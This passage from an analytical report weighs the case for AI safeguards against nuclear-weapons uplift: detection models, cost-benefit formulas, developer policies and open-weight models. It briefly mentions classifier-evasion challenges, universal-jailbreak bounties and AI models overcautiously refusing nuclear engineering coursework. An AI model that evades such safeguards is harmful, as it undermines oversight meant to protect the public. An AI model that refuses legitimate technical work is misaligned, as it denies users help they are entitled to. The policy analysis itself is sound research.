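
starts at −30. A negative gap favours the detectors. The numbers have no units. They express the authors' view, which they describe as the current consensus, that detectors are well ahead.

The two indices grow in different ways. Companies improve AI continuously because customers pay for it, so *P* follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off at 120:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)),

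where *t* is the number of years since 2025 and *g* is the growth rate. Governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis, so *D* rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7.

The gap determines the chance that someone detects a secret programme:

detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

The formula includes the 0.1 because a secret programme always runs some risk of discovery, however good its tools. A simpler formula earlier in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators gained an advantage, but the formula used here fits the definitions and the published results.

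The model's last input is the rate at which countries start secret programmes. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced countries each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting one, or 5% per year in total. The expected number of undetected attempts, *R*, is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*).

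They combine three rates of progress with two approaches to detection. Under "Limited AI", the tools that help proliferators initially double about every three years. The doubling time is 25 months under "Disruptive AI" and seven months under "Transformative AI". Detection either improves at its usual pace or gets a "moonshot", a crash programme that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. They then repeat the calculation assuming that more countries will try once secrecy looks easy, at up to four times the original rate.

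The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years:

| Progress in AI | Usual detection | Detection moonshot | Usual detection, more countries try | Moonshot, more countries try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Below 1% | 16% | Below 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI progresses slowly, but makes almost no difference if AI progresses very fast and the number of attempts stays the same. In the fast case, *P* overtakes *D* after about a year and approaches 120, while even the moonshot raises *D* only to 82. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from controlling the spread of the technology, for example by restricting access to model weights, and from reducing countries' reasons to want the bomb.

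Allison and Herzog caution that the model is a heuristic for structuring the analysis, not a prediction. That caution is warranted because the results depend on when the two curves cross, and the authors chose the starting points. The chance of detection drops sharply around the crossing, from 98% when proliferators are 10 points behind to 12% when they are 10 points ahead. At the starting gap of −30, it is above 99.99%, although Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope to match the IAEA's target of about 90%.

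The model also can't show whether fissile material remains a bottleneck. It represents physical limits on material only through the ceiling of 120, which is far above any level the detectors reach. If the ceiling were 50, proliferators would never get ahead, however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog in effect assume that limits on material won't keep proliferators behind detectors, which a supporter of the bottleneck argument would reject. A country can also avoid detection and still fail to build a weapon.

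AI can also help those trying to detect proliferation. Analysts already use it to search satellite images and look for suspicious patterns in trade and financial records. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to its inspections and remote monitoring. Allison and Herzog expect official bodies to adopt such tools more slowly than proliferators, because official bodies have to validate the tools and because governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets. The case of Iran suggests that inspectors would also still need access to sites, since better analysis of satellite images would not show what is inside a tunnel.

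### Radiological devices

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It needs no fissile material, so the bottleneck argument doesn't apply to it.

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use suitable materials every day. NNSA says that oil and gas exploration and similar surveys use more than 1,700 devices containing americium and beryllium in the United States, and that American trucks carry thousands of shipments of radioactive material a year. Of the incidents in the IAEA's database, 60% involved radioactive material other than nuclear material, and 14% involved nuclear material. According to Physics Today, nearly 70% of thefts reported in the past decade happened during authorised transport, and more than half of the material stolen that way is still missing.

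Most of these thieves probably had no interest in radiation. Devices with radioactive sources may look valuable for resale or as scrap metal, according to the IAEA, cited by the American Nuclear Society. Still, governments take the threat seriously. In November 2026, CNN reported on US intelligence that Iran was considering using a dirty bomb or chemical weapons to attack American officials in Washington. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the officials who described the intelligence disagreed about whether Iran had the ability or the intention to carry out such attacks. Iran called the report baseless.

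Easier access to radiological material does not automatically make AI restriction more valuable. Spreading contamination probably takes much less expertise than building a nuclear weapon, so AI has less to add. If *m* is 0.5 and *k* is already 0.8 in the two-factor formula, an AI system that raised *k* to 0.9 would increase the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.45. That is still a far larger absolute gain than when fissile material is scarce, but each success would do far less harm, because a radiological device contaminates an area without destroying a city.

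Physical measures can also reduce this risk directly. NNSA trains trucking companies to protect their cargo and develops systems for tracking it. It has also paid for developing an instrument that surveys rock with an electrically powered neutron generator, so that oil companies no longer need a radioactive source. Each replacement means one fewer source that could be stolen, regardless of what a thief has learned from an AI system.

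### Biological agents

Biological weapons lack a comparable bottleneck. A government can weigh its plutonium and notice if 8 kg is missing. Living organisms reproduce, so a sample too small for anyone to notice its loss can become a large quantity, and many dangerous microbes exist in nature. The equipment for growing them is also used for vaccines and ordinary research, and it fits in a normal building. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, has no inspectorate like the IAEA.

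In biology, information can also partly replace the material. Scientists have reconstructed viruses from their published genetic sequences, but there is no equivalent way to make plutonium from a description of it. In the formula, *m* is higher for biology, and knowledge can raise it further.

Biological weapons still face physical barriers. Laboratories restrict access to the most dangerous agents, and many companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. Growing an organism and turning it into a weapon also takes practical skill. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. These failures suggest that *k* was low even for a well-equipped group, which leaves a lot of room for AI to raise it.

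Scarcity is therefore a good reason to put biology first when a developer can't do everything at once. If *m* were 0.5 for a biological agent and 0.001 for fissile material, the same improvement in knowledge would add 500 times as much to the chance of success in biology. But this doesn't show that nuclear safeguards are worthless.

### Which actors the argument covers

The bottleneck argument is strongest for individuals and small groups, who make up nearly everyone a public chatbot might help. It becomes weaker as access to material improves:

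| Actor | Fissile material | Expertise without AI | Does scarcity make AI restriction less urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual or small group | Almost certainly none | Usually little | Yes |
| A country that would have to produce material | None yet | Varies | Yes, if others can detect and stop production |
| A non-nuclear country that already has material | Enough for a weapon | Often considerable | No, but AI may add little |
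| A nuclear-armed country | Plenty | Plenty | No, but AI adds little to its ability to build a bomb |
| A group or weak government that has stolen or received material | Enough for a weapon | Possibly little | No, and AI could add a lot |

Japan is an extreme example of a country with fissile material but no nuclear weapons. It owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to IPFM, or about 5,500 significant quantities. Japan has no nuclear weapons because its government has chosen not to build them, not because it lacks material or physicists, and a chatbot's answers are unlikely to affect that choice.

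The nine nuclear-armed countries had about 12,187 weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. AI might help these countries design new types of weapon, but they don't need it to build a first one. They also have their own computers and weapons laboratories, so a restriction on a commercial chatbot would hardly affect them.

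That leaves actors who have material but lack experts, such as a terrorist group with an accomplice inside a nuclear site, or a faction that seizes a store during a civil war. No group in this position is publicly known to have had enough material for a weapon. If one did, governments would try to recover the material before the group could use it, so an AI system that shortened the time needed to build a weapon by even a few weeks could matter.

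An AI developer can't tell from a conversation which of these actors it is dealing with. A user who has stolen plutonium has no reason to mention it, and one who claims to have some is probably lying or writing fiction. The developer therefore has to apply much the same rules to all users, even though scarcity makes the danger remote for all but a very few of them, and perhaps for all of them.

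## How much restriction the nuclear case justifies

A developer can't tell the rare dangerous user from everyone else, so it has to decide how much to inconvenience all users to guard against an unlikely danger. It also lacks good data for that decision. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the risk of AI helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

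### Precaution and proportionality

Under the precautionary principle, a threat of severe and irreversible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Governments wrote a version of it into the Rio Declaration on the environment in 1992. The principle suits cases where proof would come too late, and conclusive proof that a chatbot can help someone build a nuclear weapon might come only after someone had used one to do so.

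In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves that it is safe. This rule is unworkable because restrictions can also do harm. If an AI system refuses to check a reactor safety calculation, an engineer may miss an error, and nobody can prove that this will never cause an accident. Applied consistently, the rule would forbid both answering the engineer and refusing.

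The proportional form also takes the burdens of restriction into account. The Rio Declaration calls only for "cost-effective measures", and Anthropic interprets its safety policy similarly. The company aims to put significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a CBRN weapon, and rejects any reading of the policy that would impose "disproportionate costs" for the benefit gained.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a more detailed test, written for the risks of AI that automates AI research. They favour measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides even if the danger proves unlikely. The measures also should not disadvantage cautious developers or create a regulatory apparatus prone to misuse.

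A classifier that only monitors nuclear conversations does fairly well by these standards. It targets a harm that is certainly severe, and it doesn't stop anyone from using Claude. But a company that adopts it voluntarily takes on a burden that less cautious competitors avoid. A company or government could also repurpose the system to search conversations for things other than weapons work.

### Insurance, priorities and false assurance

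Anthropic treats the classifier as a worthwhile precaution because a nuclear attack would be irreversible, and nobody can rule out that a future model will help someone carry one out. The classifier makes this less likely with little disruption to users, since it flagged no benign prompts in testing. Other developers could copy it for much less than it cost to develop, so Anthropic wants them to implement similar safeguards "if they choose".

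Some evidence suggests that broadly similar safeguards slow people down. Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Those classifiers blocked answers, whereas the nuclear one only monitors. But Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a CBRN weapon, which would give a monitor many chances to detect the attempt.

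Voluntary adoption is the weak point of this position. If four of five equally good chatbots have the classifier, a careful user who knows this will choose the fifth. The other four still protect against careless users, and most people don't know which companies monitor what. A voluntary standard therefore has some value even if only some companies adopt it, but much less against the people who plan best.

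One could accept all of this and still think that, because fissile material is scarce, a company would prevent more expected harm by assigning its next safeguards engineer to a domain where materials are easier to get, such as biology. Most developers seem to agree, judging by the risks they list in their safety policies.

This is a good argument about where to assign the next engineer, but much of the effort behind the nuclear classifier could not have gone to biology. NNSA's weapons experts don't know which questions about viruses are dangerous. Hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic uses to review flagged conversations, works for every kind of misuse. Keeping an existing classifier running also takes less work than building one. The argument is therefore stronger against an elaborate expansion of nuclear safeguards than against the present classifier.

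The third position is that nuclear restrictions do harm by misleading people. If Heidy Khlaaf is right that Claude has no nuclear secrets to guard, publicity about the classifier could lead some people to believe that a company has dealt with the danger and to pay less attention to guarding plutonium. It could also lead others to conclude that a chatbot without such a safeguard could explain how to build a bomb, which would make the company's product look more powerful than it is.

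The press coverage supports part of this, since some headlines suggested that only the classifier kept users from getting blueprints. But there is no sign that any government has spent less on guarding nuclear material because of it. Exaggerated nuclear fears haven't taken hold among lawmakers either, and their AI proposals mostly focus on other dangers. Anthropic could also answer much of the objection without switching anything off, by publishing how few benign prompts it tested, saying plainly that the classifier monitors and does not block, and no longer presenting a high score on synthetic prompts as evidence that the balance is right.

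### Costs to users and staff

Anthropic's example of an overcautious AI system is one that refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework. On the published evidence, the nuclear classifier doesn't refuse anything, so such refusals would come from Claude's own training or from a classifier that blocks answers. They could be the main way restriction hurts users, but no developer appears to have published how often its models refuse legitimate questions about reactors.

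Anthropic lets certain customers use its models without the blocking classifiers if their business requires it. Its staff check individually that each customer is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. A reactor company could plausibly pass. A student working alone has no organisation to vet, so the people whom a strict filter would hurt most might also be the least likely to get an exemption. Exemptions also create a risk, because someone could steal a trusted customer's credentials. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for stolen credentials being sold.

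Developers do weaken safeguards to spare legitimate users. For the blocking classifiers it released with Claude, Anthropic aimed for a lower false-positive rate than in the chemical weapons challenge. It also used smaller models, which generally cost less to run. It acknowledged that these classifiers might be easier to get around.

Monitoring has drawbacks even for people who get their answer. When the classifier flagged Claude users' conversations about the fighting in the Middle East, the users probably never noticed, but a company had singled out political conversations for review because of their subject. Some people who know this can happen will ask fewer questions, and a journalist or diplomat with confidential sources has more to lose than most. Nobody appears to have measured how many questions about nuclear policy go unasked for this reason.

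Staff time is another cost, and a year of work by skilled testers with nuclear security clearances would be expensive. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said how many people took part in the year of red-teaming, but Anthropic's bounty for finding flaws in its CBRN classifiers gives a rough idea of the price of skilled testing. The company pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. It estimates that a good one might take 50 hours to find, which works out at $520 an hour.

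### When restriction pays

These costs can go into a break-even formula. A restriction is worth having if

Δ*p* × *H* > *U* + *R*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly probability of a nuclear attack, *H* is the harm an attack would do, *U* is the yearly cost to legitimate users and *R* is the yearly cost of running the restriction.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. An attack kills 100,000 people, and society values preventing each death at $10 million, so *H* is $1 trillion. A company handles a billion conversations a year, of which a million concern nuclear matters, and its classifier wrongly flags 37,000 of those. If each false flag costs the user $100 in lost privacy or time, *U* is $3.7 million. Staff and computing cost another $6.3 million, for a total of $10 million. The classifier then pays if it reduces the probability of an attack by more than

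$10 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 100,000 per year.

To estimate the actual reduction, assume that one serious group turns to the company's model every ten years. The group has a 0.1% chance of getting enough fissile material, and the model's help would raise its chance of building a working weapon from 30% to 60%. The classifier enables the company to cut off that help in half of all cases. Then

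Δ*p* = 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in 100,000 per year.

The expected benefit is $15 million a year, so the classifier just pays. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Each false flag costs the user $200 | $15 million | $13.7 million | Yes |
| An attack kills 50,000 people | $7.5 million | $10 million | No |
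| AI raises the chance of building a weapon only to 31% | $0.5 million | $10 million | No |
| The group has a 50% chance of getting material | $7.5 billion | $10 million | Yes |

Any of these inputs can change the conclusion in a close case, but some are more uncertain than others. A company could estimate how much false flags harm its users by asking them, and historians and physicists know a lot about what a nuclear explosion does to a city. But the reduction in probability differs by a factor of 15,000 between the last two rows, and no published data shows which row is closer to the truth. Measuring nuclear uplift would therefore do more to settle the dispute than building a more accurate classifier.

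The formula treats a tiny chance of catastrophe as equal to a guaranteed loss of the same expected size. Someone more cautious could multiply the catastrophe's harm by some factor because it is irreversible. In the 31% case, that factor would have to exceed 20 for the classifier to be worth using, so even a strong preference for caution doesn't justify every restriction.

Stricter rules fail the test more easily. If the company refused all one million nuclear conversations and each refusal cost the user $100, *U* would be $100 million, while the benefit would be at most $30 million even if the refusals stopped every dangerous group. The original numbers therefore justify monitoring nuclear conversations but not banning them.

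### How developers and lawmakers rank nuclear risk

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that they share several features, including capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. The policies of the three best-known developers have no separate threshold for nuclear weapons.

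OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. Nuclear and radiological ability is only a "research category", for which OpenAI is still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it.

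A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. The risk is obviously severe and irremediable, but it may not be net new, since so much about weapon design is already public. Measurement is the clearest problem, because OpenAI had said it could not properly assess the nuclear risk of its o1 model without secret information. If that is the reason, the lower ranking is little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

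Anthropic has given nuclear risk a lower priority. In May 2025, it used a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The weapons thresholds in its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy name only chemical and biological weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. It treats CBRN as a single area of misuse, according to a comparison by the software company Future AGI (2026).

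The laws also group the weapons together. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists CBRN as one of four risks signatories must assess. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both list help with a CBRN weapon among the catastrophes developers must plan for.

| Policy or law | Treatment of nuclear risk |
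|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Research category without a threshold |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Shares a CBRN category |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Left out of the weapons thresholds |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Covered |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Shares a CBRN category |
| EU code of practice | Shares a CBRN category |
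| California's SB 53 | Shares a CBRN category |
| New York's RAISE Act | Shares a CBRN category |

OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice because their documents differ. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has four risk tiers (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control), which match the four risks in the EU code. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. The documents probably differ because the companies' voluntary policies concentrate on abilities they think their models are close to having, while lawmakers adopted a standard list of weapons of mass destruction.

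When nuclear and biological risks share a category, a company can satisfy the law mostly with biology tests and do little nuclear testing. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks that draws on the EU code and SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Recent proposals for new AI rules mostly do not name nuclear weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to the US government covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. It does not list nuclear weapons among the main risks to regulate, even though Anthropic hopes other developers will copy its nuclear classifier. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and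 alignment before adding "other threats to national security". Senator Maria Cantwell's framework names chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

The federal government's own tests are harder to assess. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing new models by the start of August 2026 but has kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Press accounts say it focuses on cybersecurity.

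*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal that names no author, would give DOE's nuclear laboratories a larger role. They would set hazard levels for AI together with the standards agency NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their models and facilities.

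The proposal bases its scale on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Those systems rely on something an inspector can identify, such as the amount of radioactive material in a building or the organism in a freezer. An AI model's ability to help with a weapon has no comparable unit, so the agencies would first need measurements of uplift, which nobody has published. The examiners could be useful sooner if some held nuclear security clearances, because they could then test whether a company's classifier misses anything important, which neither Anthropic's staff nor the public can do now. The proposal does not discuss limits on the examiners' access to users' conversations, though it would need them.

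Congress may take up some of these ideas. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act, a bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". A model that gave someone workable help with a nuclear weapon might qualify. However, the law firm thinks divided government makes the timing and scope of any AI law uncertain.

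### Models that anyone can download

Developers' monitoring doesn't cover an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Zhang and Henderson point out that such a model is extremely difficult to filter and that its developer can't take it back once it is public.

Open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed ones. *After Mythos*, from the US think tank IAPS, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a rough guide to how far open models lag. A dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed American model might be available to download, without any monitoring, less than a year later. NNSA and Anthropic took sixteen months to get from their first tests to a classifier. If developers started work on a safeguard only after discovering such an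 ability, open models could already have the ability by the time the safeguard was ready.

In the break-even example, the classifier is justified only if it cuts off help in at least a third of cases. It initially cuts off help in half, so it would no longer be justified if more than a third of dangerous users switched to an open model. Switching takes some effort, though, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Many people therefore use them through hosting companies, which could run nuclear classifiers themselves.

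US policy does little to close this gap. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the federal review exempts open-source models. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the review would exempt lower-cost software. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing both open and closed models, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. His tests would cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards.

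One reply is to filter the data before training, which, unlike a classifier, still protects the model after someone downloads it. But filtering limits what any model can recall much more than what it can derive, and a user who has a sensitive document can still paste it into the conversation. Filtering also depends on developers choosing to do it, including those in countries where NNSA has no influence.

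The other reply is to control material instead of information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an average person can get nuclear secrets from an AI model, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on intervening at later stages. For nuclear weapons, that means guarding and tracking fissile material. AI may help with this. A 2026 National Academies webinar, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, considered how AI could monitor nuclear materials and facilities, and how reactor developers could use it to compare designs before building them.

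Guarding nuclear material works whichever AI model an attacker uses, if any, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor students' homework. It does little about a country such as Iran, which may already have enough uranium for several weapons. For most organisations, guarding material and running classifiers don't compete for money, because governments pay for guards and inspectors while companies pay for classifiers. If Anthropic switched its classifier off, plutonium would be no better protected. NNSA is an exception because it both protects material and tests chatbots. If its budget forced a choice, it should protect the material first.
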